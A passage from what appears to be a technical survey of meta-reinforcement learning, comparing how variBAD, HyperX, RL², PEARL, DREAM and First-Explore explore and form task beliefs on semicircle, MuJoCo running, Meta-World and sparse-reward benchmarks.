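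*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* shows a less successful example of variBAD on the same task, in which it takes several attempts to reach the goal. HyperX searches more strategically in its example path and returns to the goal sooner. But averaged over all goals, HyperX reached a slightly lower final return than variBAD. Two conflicting example paths are not enough to tell how often variBAD sweeps the semicircle systematically. Measuring the share of the arc that each agent covers in its first episode, averaged over goals and training runs, would answer this directly.

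The semicircle task also doesn't show that an explicit belief is necessary. In *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), a recurrent agent without variBAD's reconstruction of states and rewards learned faster on the semicircle and reached a higher return than PEARL and an off-policy version of variBAD (one that can reuse data from earlier policies). The comparison again measured return, so it doesn't show whether the recurrent agent swept the arc more systematically.

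### Learning to search from agents that never searched

Dorfman and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn to explore without acting during meta-training. They trained a separate ordinary agent on each of 80 goals on the semicircle, saved the complete training logs, and trained a variBAD-like agent on the logs alone. In most of the logged behaviour, agents went straight to goals they had already learned, so the new agent had to learn a search strategy that appeared in hardly any of its data.

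Their method trains variBAD's encoder on the logs, then runs it over every partial record to compute the belief an agent would have held at each step. It attaches these beliefs to the recorded states. A standard off-policy algorithm can then learn which actions earn the most reward from each pair of state and belief.

Applying this directly fails on the semicircle because the logs do not show how the tasks differ. Suppose an agent earns reward at the left end in one log, and an agent earns reward at the right end in another. The logs could come from two tasks with one goal each or from a single task with goals at both ends. Neither agent went to the other's goal, so the logs cannot rule out a single task. Dorfman and colleagues call this *MDP ambiguity*. They prove that it cannot arise if, for every pair of tasks, the logs of both include some state and action where the two tasks differ.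 Dense rewards usually satisfy this condition because the tasks differ almost everywhere. On the semicircle, tasks with well-separated goals differ only in the small areas around those goals, and each agent visits only its own goal.

Humplik and colleagues could leave the agent's action probabilities out of the belief because their agent acted without knowing the task. The logged agents had each learned their own task, so Bayes' rule adds a factor at every step, $\pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$, the probability that the agent trained on task $w$ takes the recorded action. A walk towards the left end is then strong evidence that the goal is there, because the logged agent knew where the goal was. The same inference is wrong for a new agent that is still searching.

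The belief maps show that, without a correction, the new agent's belief settled on the first point of the arc it reached, whether or not the goal was there, and the agent failed to find the goal. In this case the explicit belief was useful to the researchers as well as to the agent, because a low return alone would not have shown why the search failed.

Their correction, reward relabelling, uses an episode from an agent trained on another goal as one of the two episodes in a training record, and recalculates its rewards for the current task. Most of these episodes lead to a part of the arc without the goal, so the encoder learns that reaching a point on the arc does not imply reward. With this change, the belief started evenly spread over the semicircle and narrowed as the robot searched. The robot swept the arc in the first episode and went directly to the goal in the second.

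Relabelling requires the reward rule of each training task, which the designers usually know. It does not work when the tasks differ in how the world responds to actions. In the Escape-Room task, for example, the robot must find an opening in a circular wall. For this task, the team collected new data by running each agent's policy in other agents' tasks. The trained robot searched along the wall and, once it had found the opening, left directly in the next episode.

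They also replaced the dot with a simulated four-legged robot on the same semicircle. The ordinary agents could not learn this task from sparse reward, so Dorfman and colleagues gave them dense reward while collecting data and substituted the sparse reward afterwards. The table shows average returns for three sets of logs, which differ in the agents' starting positions. All test runs began from one fixed position. Conservative Q-learning discourages an agent from taking actions that are rare in its data.

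| Starting positions in the logs | Average return | With conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| Anywhere except on the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

More varied data raised the return by about 60 to 70 points. The more cautious learning method raised it by 4 to 14 points, which is within the spread of the three training runs. Even with one fixed starting position, the robot learned to search for the goal. Probably no logged agent had walked along the arc, so the robot must have pieced its search together from parts of other paths.

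On both semicircle tasks, the agent earned far more than a PEARL agent that could collect its own data, but the comparison covers only the first two episodes. With a reward radius of 0.2, two straight walks from the centre can check at most 26% of the arc, so even a perfect posterior sampler would usually have found nothing by then. The gap confirms that sweeping beats posterior sampling here, but it does not measure how well either agent learned its own strategy.

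### Beyond a single arc

The standard running tasks usually give reward at every step, so a robot can identify the task within a few steps. This makes them a weak test of search, and a high score may only mean that the robot runs well. On the semicircle, an agent gets no information until it reaches the goal area, and its path shows whether it sweeps the arc or makes a series of guesses.

As in the corridor, however, a perfect sweep is weak evidence that the robot maintains a belief about the goal's location, because it can finish the search in one episode. Shorter episodes would be more demanding. With 25 steps, the robot could reach the arc and check just over half of it, so the best plan for the second episode would depend on remembering which part it had searched.

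The learned route also depends on the known shape of the arc. If the goals lay on an arc of radius 1.3, a robot that kept sweeping at radius 1.0 would pass 0.3 from each goal and never earn a reward. In *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Qian (2025) train an agent's belief to record how similar tasks are, and report better adaptation to tasks outside the training distribution than earlier methods achieved. A similarity measure may help an agent reuse a familiar search, but the agent cannot use it to work out where to look if the new goals lie somewhere its training never covered.

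The semicircle is also small in a mathematical sense, since one angle describes each goal. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, study how many training tasks an agent needs as the number of such quantities, $D$, grows. For a policy planned from $N$ training tasks, their bound on the shortfall from Bayes-optimal play is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + D}},$$

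where $\alpha$ depends on how smoothly the probabilities vary across tasks. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 9,000 tasks when $D = 1$, about 117,000 when $D = 2$ (a goal anywhere in a disc, for example) and about 17 million when $D = 4$. These numbers come from a worst-case guarantee, and 80 to 100 training goals were enough in the semicircle experiments. But the rapid growth suggests that success with one unknown angle is a poor guide to tasks with several unknowns.

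Rimon and colleagues found such a failure in variBAD. In their Rooms task, the agent passes through a row of rooms and must find a goal in each before moving on. With four rooms, variBAD's decoder wrongly predicted reward right next to the agent, which then stayed where it was. When they trained the decoder on only the ten steps around the current one, its nearby predictions became much more accurate, its distant ones became worse, and the return rose with both four and five rooms. On the 5×5 grid, by contrast, predicting only the next step had lowered variBAD's return. How far ahead the decoder should predict therefore depends on the task, and a belief that guides search well along one arc may mislead the agent when there are several goals to find.

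## Simulated running robots

In the most widely used robot tests in meta-reinforcement learning, a robot with many joints must learn to run, but it can find out almost at once which task it faces. The semicircle robot, by contrast, can steer freely but has to search for its goal. The running tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. At each step the agent observes the positions, angles and speeds of the robot's body parts and sets the turning force at every driven joint.

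### How quickly the reward reveals the task

Zintgraf and colleagues used six of these tasks in 2021. Beck and colleagues spell out the reward rules for four of them.

| Task | Robot | What the agent does not know | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahDir | A flat "half cheetah" with six driven joints | Whether to run forwards or backwards | Speed in the right direction, minus a cost for effort |
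| AntDir | Four legs, eight driven joints | Whether to run forwards or backwards | Speed in the right direction, plus 1 for surviving the step, minus costs for effort and contact |
| Humanoid | Human-shaped | Whether to run forwards or backwards | Informative at every step |
| HalfCheetahVel | Half cheetah | The target speed, from 0 to 3 | Minus the gap between actual and target speed, minus a cost for effort |
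| AntGoal | Four legs, eight driven joints | The position to reach | Informative at every step |
| Walker | A torso on two legs, six driven joints | 65 physical quantities, such as body mass and friction | Forward speed, plus 1 for surviving the step, minus a cost for effort |

HalfCheetahDir is simple enough to work out exactly. Write $v$ for the robot's forward speed, $c$ for the cost of its effort and $r$ for the reward. The agent observes $v$ and can learn to work out $c$ from its own action. If the task is to run forwards, $r = v - c$, and if it is to run backwards, $r = -v - c$. Therefore

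$$r + c = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the task is to run forwards} \\ -v & \text{if the task is to run backwards.} \end{cases}$$

The belief starts at (1/2, 1/2) and becomes (1, 0) or (0, 1) after the first step in which the robot moves at all, because even a drift of 0.05 makes the two possible rewards differ by 0.1. Random movements therefore provide this information as quickly as planned ones would, and the agent never has to give up reward to get it.

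Uncertainty about direction therefore reduces the return very little. Suppose a robot that sets off the wrong way loses ten steps of running before it turns round. It does this half the time, so it loses five steps on average, or 2.5% of a 200-step episode. How fast it runs determines nearly all the rest of its return.

A posterior sampler does much worse at first because it picks a direction and keeps to it for the whole episode. If it runs equally well both ways, its average reward from running is zero in the first episode. An exact posterior sampler has identified the correct direction by the start of the second episode. The first episode can therefore distinguish an agent that updates its behaviour during the episode from one that does not, but it is weak evidence of how well either would search.

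HalfCheetahVel requires even less exploration. The robot starts almost at rest and the target speed is never negative, so the difference between actual and target speed in the first reward is approximately the target speed. In AntGoal, if the reward is the negative distance to the goal, rewards at three points not on one line are enough to determine the goal's position.

Walker is different because the robot cannot learn 65 quantities in a few steps. But it learns about its body by walking, which also earns the reward. Uncertainty could still matter, since a fall ends the episode. A robot unsure of its own weight might do well to start cautiously, but that would test caution rather than exploration.

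### variBAD against the other agents

Zintgraf and colleagues ran these tests twice, for the 2020 conference version of the variBAD work and for the 2021 journal version. They trained variBAD and RL² to maximize total reward over two episodes, but were mainly interested in performance in the first. They also trained a task-informed policy, which receives a description of the task, as an approximate upper limit on performance.

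The other baselines adapt more slowly by design. PEARL draws one guess about the task for each episode. E-MAML learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, and its training accounts for the starting policy's need to gather useful data. ProMP has the same aim, and its training rule limits how far each update can change the policy. E-MAML and ProMP usually collect about 20 episodes before an update, but here they had to update after every episode.

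| | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | HalfCheetahDir, HalfCheetahVel, AntDir, Walker | The same four, AntGoal and Humanoid |
| Training runs per method and task | 5 | 10 |
| Agents that adapted within the first episode | variBAD and RL² | variBAD and RL² |
| Tasks on which the text puts RL² behind variBAD | HalfCheetahDir | All except HalfCheetahVel, where the two were level |
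| When PEARL began to do well | Third episode | Third episode |

In both the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper, variBAD's first-episode return came close to that of the task-informed policy on several tasks. RL² fell behind on one of four tasks in 2020 and on five of six in 2021. Two of those five tasks were new, and RL² had already fallen behind on a third in 2020, so its result changed only on AntDir and Walker.

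More training runs can reveal smaller differences, but the training settings changed too. The policy makes two passes over each batch of data in the 2020 listing and sixteen in the 2021 listing for HalfCheetahDir. Extra passes take little compute for variBAD, which can reuse its stored beliefs, while RL² must rerun its recurrent network each time. Either change could have widened the gap. For Walker, Zintgraf and colleagues' 2020 results also used the versions of variBAD and the task-informed policy from halfway through training, because the performance of both declined afterwards.

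PEARL's results show how much the return depends on running skill. In 2020, once it had adapted, it scored slightly higher than the task-informed policy. Knowing the task cannot be a disadvantage, so PEARL must have run better. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest the training algorithm was the reason. They trained the task-informed policy with PPO, which learns only from recent data, whereas PEARL uses SAC, which also learns from old data. Changing the algorithm therefore affected the return more than knowing the task from the start.

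Posterior sampling explains only part of PEARL's slow start. In HalfCheetahDir, an exact posterior sampler would run the right way from the second episode, but PEARL sometimes still ran the wrong way in that episode. Some of the delay must come from how PEARL forms its belief or turns that belief into action.

Hoppmann and Scholz note that variBAD earned three times as much reward as PEARL on some of these tasks, and they interpret this as adapting three times as fast. But the ratio does not measure adaptation speed. An agent that guesses the direction for a whole episode earns close to nothing on average, so the ratio could be almost any size, even though the guesser needs only one more episode to adapt. They also report that on running tasks outside the training distribution, variBAD's total reward ranged from −100 to −300, while the transformer agent TrMRL, which has no explicit belief,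 stayed at around −100.

### Pictures of running left and right

Zintgraf and colleagues plot the robot's position over the first three episodes of HalfCheetahDir when the task is to run left. variBAD and RL² turn left during the first episode. PEARL acts on its current guess about the direction, so it can run right in the first two episodes.

They also plot variBAD's belief during one episode of each task. The means and variances change within a few steps, about as quickly as the robot settles on a direction, and the variances shrink as the agent gathers data. Several means have opposite signs in the two tasks.

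These pictures show that variBAD identifies the direction during the episode and encodes it in its belief. They do not show that the agent uses the variances, since RL² makes the same turn and has none. As on the grid, the means alone could encode the uncertainty, for example by staying near zero until the agent knows the direction. And because one twitch reveals the direction, the pictures cannot show a search.

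The belief is also harder to interpret here than on the 5×5 grid, where the decoder gives a probability for every cell. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest training a separate network, for analysis only, to predict the true task from the belief, but did not train one.

In all six environments, variBAD trains its decoder to predict rewards and not the robot's next state, because this gave better returns. This includes Walker, where the tasks differ only in their physics and the reward rule is always the same. If the decoder receives the robot's new state as input, as in the settings for HalfCheetahDir, it can get the speed from that state and needs almost no information about body mass or friction. variBAD's belief on Walker may therefore contain little about the physics that the agent is uncertain of.

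### Memory-only agents with a hypernetwork

The comparison with RL² leaves open whether memory-only agents are worse at these tasks or only harder to train. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) argues that a well-tuned recurrent agent does at least as well as specialised methods, including variBAD, on most of the tasks used to test those methods. Beck and colleagues found this evidence weak. On the paper's four MuJoCo tasks, the recurrent agent beat variBAD on one, matched it on one and lost clearly on two, and it had received more tuning than variBAD.

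Their own study, which tuned every method equally, centres on the recurrent hypernetwork, an agent whose memory generates the policy's weights. This agent also did best on the 5×5 grid. The starting weights are important, and Beck and colleagues set them so that the hypernetwork at first produces the same policy whatever the agent has seen. Training can then teach one general way of running before it makes the policy depend on the agent's experience.

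They compared this agent with four that infer the task explicitly. One was variBAD with a hypernetwork. The other three learned to predict a description of the true task, and their policies received the mean and variance of the belief. The last column gives results for a simpler memory-only agent, which receives the state as a second input but has no hypernetwork.

| Task | Recurrent hypernetwork against the task-inference agents | Simpler agent against the recurrent hypernetwork |
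|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahDir | Higher return, by a wide margin | Lower |
| AntDir | Higher return, by a wide margin | Similar |
| HalfCheetahVel | Slightly higher final return, all close together | Similar |
| Walker | About level; one agent learned slightly faster and another ended slightly higher | Lower |

Beck and colleagues expected task inference to help on Walker because it has the most unknowns, but even there the gain was small. The two task-inference agents that came out ahead on Walker were among the worst on HalfCheetahDir. On the two direction tasks, agents with an explicit spread in their belief earned less reward than an agent without one. With three runs per agent, the small differences mean little, but the wide margins on the direction tasks are harder to dismiss.

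A plain RL² agent performed poorly throughout. As on the grid, its policy receives the state only through the recurrent memory, which here must pass on 17 or 27 fast-changing numbers at every step instead of a position. Beck and colleagues found that on Walker, RL²'s outputs became more sensitive to this memory during training, while the outputs of agents that also received the state directly became less sensitive. They suspect that high sensitivity makes training unstable, though they call the analysis preliminary.

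With ordinary starting weights, the hypernetwork agent was one of the two worst agents in the Walker comparison, along with plain RL², even though it had the same memory, inputs and ability to represent uncertainty as the best agent.

The recurrent hypernetwork's advantage extends beyond running to a Minecraft task that depends more on long memory than on good search. The agent sees a red or green signal, passes through 16 rooms and must then turn the way the signal indicated. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to do this reliably within two episodes, while variBAD with a hypernetwork did not.

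### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In the doctoral thesis *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck (2025) concludes that training on reward alone works well only with hypernetworks. The table does not fully support this conclusion, since the simpler agent did about as well on AntDir and HalfCheetahVel.

Newer work has also found good running agents without hypernetworks. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, trained three memory-only agents on AntDir, HalfCheetahVel and versions of Walker and a hopping robot with altered physics. One agent had an LSTM memory and one a transformer. The memory of the third is just a running sum,

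$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} E(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the record of step $i$ and $E$ is a network that turns it into a vector. Like the exact belief about a fixed task, a sum does not depend on the order of the evidence. If the belief has the shape that PEARL assumes, a product of bell curves, such a sum can even store it exactly.

All three agents learned at similar speeds and ended with similar returns, over three runs each. By design, the running sum passes the reordering test that Chen, Du and colleagues' transformers failed on bandits. If running tasks required careful tracking of evidence, one would expect that property to have helped. Hwang and colleagues did not include variBAD, so they give no direct comparison with an explicit belief.

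Two other studies used HalfCheetahVel. Najar and colleagues compared their memory-only agent with RL², PEARL and variBAD over five runs with limited training. Their agent earned high returns from the first episode onward. They take this to mean that its memory lets it infer the target speed quickly. But any agent could infer the speed from the first reward, and when training is limited, the agent that learns to run soonest has a large advantage.

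*Model of Models* (2026) compares two ways for an agent to use its belief about the task. Both agents infer the task from the first episode and act on it in the second. One receives the inferred task as an extra input, and the other uses it to adjust the policy's weights, much as a hypernetwork does. Their best returns over three runs were −50 ± 15 and −57 ± 5, respectively, a statistical tie. At the end of training, the agent with the extra input was ahead, at −48 ± 11 against −70 ± 11. Hypernetworks therefore do not always perform better, but because both agents infer the task, the comparison does not show whether a policy needs such a belief.

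A return of −50 over 200 steps is an average shortfall of 0.25 per step, which includes the penalty for effort and the reward lost while reaching the target speed. Since the agents already had a full episode of evidence, hardly any of the shortfall, or of the difference between the agents, can come from exploration.

### Better running or better exploring

Return on these tasks depends on both identifying the task and running well, but mostly on running well. In the two-direction example, knowing the task from the start is worth about 2.5% of an episode. If two agents both turn the right way within a few steps, any much larger difference in their returns must come mainly from how well they run.

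variBAD has a plausible advantage in learning to run. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that RL² learns more slowly and less stably because its reward signal has to travel back through the recurrent network, which variBAD's design avoids. This also saves time. By their rough estimates, training on HalfCheetahDir took about 48 hours for variBAD and 60 for RL².

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Letting the reward signal reach variBAD's encoder helped slightly on AntDir but could hurt on AntGoal. The results of Beck and colleagues suggest that the starting weights and how the state reaches the policy matter at least as much. Their agent did very well even though a reward signal also travels back through its recurrent network.

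On these tasks, variBAD's lead over RL² is evidence that it is easier to train, not that it explores better. Likewise, the recurrent hypernetwork's wide margins on HalfCheetahDir and AntDir do not show that memory-only agents search well, since neither task requires a search.

Even the later episodes are ambiguous. In the 2020 version, RL² did worse on HalfCheetahVel after the robot returned to its starting position. Besides implementation details, Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the sudden change in state may disturb the hidden state, or that the agent may have stopped storing the target because a robot already running at the right speed can infer the target from its own movement. The second explanation is incomplete, because the first reward after the reset reveals the target again. The agent must also have failed to use that reward as it had in the first episode, which suggests unstable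 memory rather than poor exploration.

### A running task that would test search

A running task tests search only if the robot gets no reward until it reaches the right place. The task in which a four-legged robot looks for a goal on a semicircle meets this condition, but the robot can still solve it by sweeping the semicircle the same way every time. A test of search should therefore also make the best route depend on what the agent has learned so far.

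A half cheetah on a straight track could provide such a test. Suppose one post stands 4 metres to its right and another 2 metres to its left. One of them, with equal probability, is the goal, and the robot earns 1 for every step it spends there. Before it sets off, it sees a few flashes, each of which points to the correct post with probability 0.6. At 0.1 metres per step, the robot needs 40 steps to the far post, 20 to the near one and 60 from one to the other. If the far post is the goal with probability $p$, the average number of steps to the goal is

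$$40p + 100(1-p) \quad \text{(far post first)}, \qquad 20(1-p) + 80p \quad \text{(near post first)}.$$

The two are equal at $p = 2/3$.

| Flashes for the far post minus flashes for the near post | Probability that the far post is the goal | Average steps, far post first | Average steps, near post first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 60% | 64 | 56 |
| 2 | 69% | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 77% | 53.7 | 66.3 |

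When the far post leads by one flash, the robot should still check the near post first, although the far one is more likely to be the goal. When the far post leads by two, the robot should go there. An agent that tracks only the most likely post would go to the far one in both cases. A posterior sampler would choose the far post 60% of the time with a lead of one and 69% with a lead of two, and would stay there until the episode ended even if it found nothing.

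The choice of when to switch posts depends little on running skill. A robot that runs at half the speed takes twice as long on every leg, so it should switch at the same probability if the episode is long enough to reach both posts. An experimenter could record which post each agent visits first and whether it turns back, instead of inferring how it searched from its reward. Shortening the episode until the robot can reach only one post would test whether it remembers a failure across the reset.

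Tasks of this kind can separate the three kinds of memory that were indistinguishable on the running robots. Hwang and colleagues tested them in a T-shaped maze where the agent needs information from one particular place to choose the right turn. When the agent had to collect that information itself, the running sum kept its performance in corridors of up to 600 steps. The transformer did worse than it did in a version that tests only memory, and the LSTM fell behind at 600 steps. These results are the best of only two runs.

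Such a test would still need to control for training. Learning to run is itself hard when rewards are this rare, so every agent should start from the same pretrained running controller and learn only where to go. The agents should also have the same network size and training algorithm, and direct access to the robot's state. A task-informed policy trained in the same way would give a fair upper limit on performance, which the 2020 comparison with PEARL lacked.

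## Learning to explore when reward is rare in training

A half cheetah that earns reward only at a distant post can learn to search for it only if it sometimes reaches the post during training. Rare reward therefore creates two exploration problems. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces HyperX as a follow-up to variBAD, calls them *task-exploration* and *meta-exploration*. Task-exploration is how a trained agent investigates a new task at test time. Meta-exploration is how an agent tries different ways of investigating during meta-training to find out which works best. The robot cook does task-exploration when it opens drawers to find the spices, and meta-exploration when it tests over many practice kitchens whether it is quicker to open every drawer or to read a plan on the wall. Reward lost in meta-exploration does not matter, because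 only the finished agent's performance counts.

An explicit belief helps with task-exploration but does not solve meta-exploration. Suppose no training trial reaches the goal, so every recorded reward is −0.1. variBAD's decoder can then predict the rewards perfectly by always outputting −0.1, whatever the belief. The KL term is zero if the belief never moves from the prior, so a belief that ignores all evidence minimizes the prediction loss. The policy then receives the same uninformative belief at every step. Every trial also earns the same total reward, so training on reward does not favor one way of searching over another.

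### Robot-arm tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its ML1 benchmark, the arm must reach a target position, push an object to it, or pick up an object and place it there. The agent is not given the target position. It trains on 50 variations of one of these tasks and is tested on new ones. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues trained variBAD over two episodes of 150 steps, with a reward that guides the arm towards the target. The table shows the percentage of successful test runs.

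| Agent | Episode tested | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| variBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

The benchmark's designers produced the PEARL and RL² figures with their own implementations, so the gap on the first two tasks does not isolate the effect of variBAD's belief.

variBAD's 29% success rate on pick-and-place is an average over 20 seeds. Six learned the task and 14 learned nothing, so the six must have succeeded about 97% of the time. All 20 agents had the same networks and the same kind of belief, so the design can represent a good strategy, since six of them learned one. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the other 14 did not explore enough during training. Lengthening the episodes to 200 steps helped somewhat, which fits their explanation, because an arm that moves almost at random is more likely to grasp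 the object if it has more time.

### How HyperX explores during training

HyperX keeps variBAD's belief and adds two bonuses to the training reward. One rewards the agent for reaching a new combination of state $s$ and belief $b$:

$$r_{\text{hyper}}(s_t, b_t) = \lVert f(s_t, b_t) - g(s_t, b_t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $f$ is a network trained to copy $g$'s output for every pair the agent has visited. The error is large for unfamiliar pairs and shrinks with repeated visits. A place the agent knows well can therefore receive a bonus again once the belief has changed, which encourages the agent to try out ways to use new information.

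This bonus has a weakness early in training, when the beliefs do not yet mean anything. The agent may use up the novelty of many places before its belief can distinguish one task from another. HyperX therefore also rewards the agent for reaching places where the decoder predicts badly:

$$r_{\text{error}} = -\mathbb{E}_{m \sim b_t}\big[\log p(r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, m) + \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m)\big].$$

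The belief already includes the latest reward and state, so a well-trained decoder can reproduce them. A large error means the encoder and decoder need more data from that place. If only the rewards differ between tasks, HyperX uses only the reward term. HyperX reduces the weight of both bonuses during training so that the finished agent maximises reward alone. It thus uses uncertainty to decide which experience to collect in training, as well as giving the policy a belief at test.

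### Sparse tasks where variBAD and RL² fail

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* includes a test called Treasure Mountain. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, with a mountain of radius 0.5 in the middle. On each of 100 steps, the agent earns 10 if it is at the treasure and loses at least 5 otherwise. From the mountain top, it can see the treasure's coordinates.

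An agent that moves 0.1 per step and walks round the circle needs about 30 steps on average to find the treasure. One that climbs the mountain and then walks straight to the treasure needs about 18. Saving those 12 steps gains about 180 points, while the climb adds only about 2 points in penalties. Early in training, however, climbing looks like a mistake, because an agent that has not yet learned to use the coordinates wastes about 18 steps on the mountain and loses 270 points.

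variBAD, RL² and the agent of Humplik and colleagues, which trains its belief on the true task, always learned to walk round the circle. HyperX learned to climb in all ten seeds. It first searched the circle, then began to stay on the mountain top, where the decoder's errors made the bonus high. Its reward fell during this phase, before it learned to go from the top to the treasure. With the error bonus alone, seven of ten seeds learned to climb, and with the novelty bonus alone the agent learned only to walk round the circle.

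An experiment in a three-room grid shows why HyperX's novelty bonus depends on the agent's belief as well as its position. A goal in the middle room gives a reward of 1 per step. Reaching it unlocks a goal in an outer room that gives 10, which unlocks a third goal back in the middle room that gives 100. Over three seeds, variBAD stopped at the first goal. Adding a bonus for new positions got it to the second, but it stopped there because it had already explored the middle room thoroughly. HyperX returned to the middle room and found the third goal, because its belief had changed and the combination of room and belief was new.

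The clearest result comes from a sparse version of HalfCheetahDir. The robot must run left or right, but it gets no reward for speed until it is more than 5 units from the start. Until then, it is only penalized for effort. It has 200 steps, and the best plan is to run one way and turn round if there is no reward. The exact belief about the correct direction can be computed here. It stays at (1/2, 1/2) until the first informative reward and then becomes certain. One agent was given this belief, and the experiment compared four kinds of agent, with and without bonuses. The table shows average returns.

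| Agent | No bonus | Novelty of state | Novelty of state and belief | Novelty of state and belief, plus decoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | −3.0 | 639 | 824 | not needed |
| variBAD | −1.1 | not reported | 462 | 819.6 (HyperX) |
| RL² | −0.7 | 463 | 477 | not available |
| Humplik and colleagues' agent | −0.1 | not reported | 840 | 850 |

Even a perfect belief did not help without a bonus. Moving in the middle of the track took effort and earned no reward, so the robot stayed there and never reached a place where the belief would change. PEARL, E-MAML and ProMP also scored just below zero.

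An explicit belief did help in another way. With only a novelty bonus, variBAD and RL² scored about the same (462 and 477) when RL²'s hidden state was used in place of a belief. Adding the error bonus raised variBAD's score to 819.6, but RL² cannot use that bonus because it has no decoder whose errors could be measured. The scores without the error bonus are a little over half the maximum, which fits an agent that runs one way and gives up if that is wrong, although an average over seeds could also mix complete successes and failures. The designers saw this behaviour in agents whose only bonus was for new states, which returned to the middle of the track and stayed there.

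The bonuses also need tuning. Over three seeds, raising the novelty predictor's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut HyperX's return on this task to 108, and giving the random network smaller or larger initial weights lowered the return to between 533 and 766.

### Rare reward is not always a problem

In a sparse version of AntGoal, a four-legged robot searches for a goal up to 3 units from the start and gets guidance only within 1 unit of it. HyperX had the highest success rate over ten seeds, followed by variBAD, while RL² and PEARL learned to find only goals near the start. variBAD sometimes learned to search in a spiral without an exploration bonus, though less efficiently than HyperX. Its partial success is probably due to goals close to the start, which the robot can find with little searching and build on to find more distant ones. The sparse half-cheetah task has no goals that close.

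Results on Meta-World support the same reading. When the arm received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, variBAD still reached 100% success on reach and push without bonuses. MetaCURE, which trains a separate exploration policy with a bonus for gaining information, scored 46% and 25% after ten episodes in its designers' own tests. The reaching task is easier than it sounds, because an episode counts as a success if the arm meets the condition at any moment. An arm that swept past every possible target would score 100% without recognising the right one.

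HyperX made little difference on pick-and-place. With the guiding reward, nine of 20 seeds learned the task with HyperX and six of 20 with variBAD, and the average success rates were 43% and 29%. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, HyperX would have at least nine of the 15 successes about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. With the sparse reward, only one of 20 seeds learned anything under each method. The bonuses did not help the arm discover by chance that it must first grasp the object.

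### Separating exploring from exploiting

HyperX still trains one policy both to explore and to use what it finds. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, argue that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent cannot learn that information is valuable until it can use it, and it cannot learn to use information it never collects.

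Suppose each trial has two episodes. In the first, one of eight actions reveals the task. In the second, one action, different in each task, gives a reward of 1. At first the agent cannot use the information about the task, so the revealing action seems worthless. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action that looks best, it tries the revealing action only about once in 80 trials. In those trials it must learn which action to take in the second episode of each task. The agent explores this little even though reward from the first episode does not count, so exploring there would not lower its score.

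Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle by using a label for each training task. One network turns the label into a short vector, while an exploiting policy learns to earn reward from that vector. A penalty on the information in the vector removes facts that do not affect reward. The exploring policy then earns reward for experience that helps a decoder to reconstruct the vector. With $z$ for the vector, $g(\tau_{:t})$ for the decoder's guess after $t$ steps and $c$ for a small cost per step, this reward is

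$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \lVert z - g(\tau_{:t}) \rVert^2 - \lVert z - g(\tau_{:t+1}) \rVert^2 - c.$$

The exploration reward is positive when the latest step improves the guess by more than $c$. It does not depend on how well the exploiting policy performs, so the agent can learn to explore before it can exploit.

Liu and colleagues proved that, in a simple family of problems like the example above, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL², by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They also tested a grid where coloured buses lead to unknown places near the goals. DREAM learned to read a map of the destinations in one version and to ignore useless grey buses in another. variBAD and two other agents that learn to explore and exploit together did no better than an agent that never explores and walks to the goal, and variBAD took about three million steps to reach that level.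 Posterior sampling would ignore the map, just as it ignores the oracle lever in the oracle bandit.

DREAM uses uncertainty differently from variBAD. Its decoder produces a single estimate with a fixed spread, so the output does not show how uncertain that estimate is. The policy explores using a memory of its experience so far, and the estimate of what remains unknown influences the policy through the training reward.

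Separate policies also help where exploring costs reward, as in the deceptive tasks of *First-Explore, then Exploit*, by Ben Norman and Jeff Clune. In the Dark Treasure Room, each hidden object gives a reward drawn evenly from −4 to 2, so a new object costs 1 on average. One in three is worth having, and those give 1 on average. Suppose an agent explores in the first of ten episodes, avoids the bad objects afterwards and returns to each good one with probability $q$ per episode. Its expected gain per object found is

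$$-1 + 9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times q = 3q - 1,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above one third. An untrained agent that cannot tell good objects from bad ones loses even more by returning. Reward therefore teaches it to avoid exploring before it has learned to exploit.

The First-Explore agent has an exploring policy and an exploiting policy, which share a transformer except for its last layer. The exploring policy learns to imitate episodes after which the exploiting policy does better than before, while the exploiting policy learns to imitate episodes that match or beat the best return so far. After training, the designers choose how many episodes the agent explores before it switches to exploiting. The table gives average total rewards over five training runs.

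| Task | First-Explore | RL² | variBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe lever, 100 pulls | 127.7 | 56.1 | left out | left out | 5.2 |
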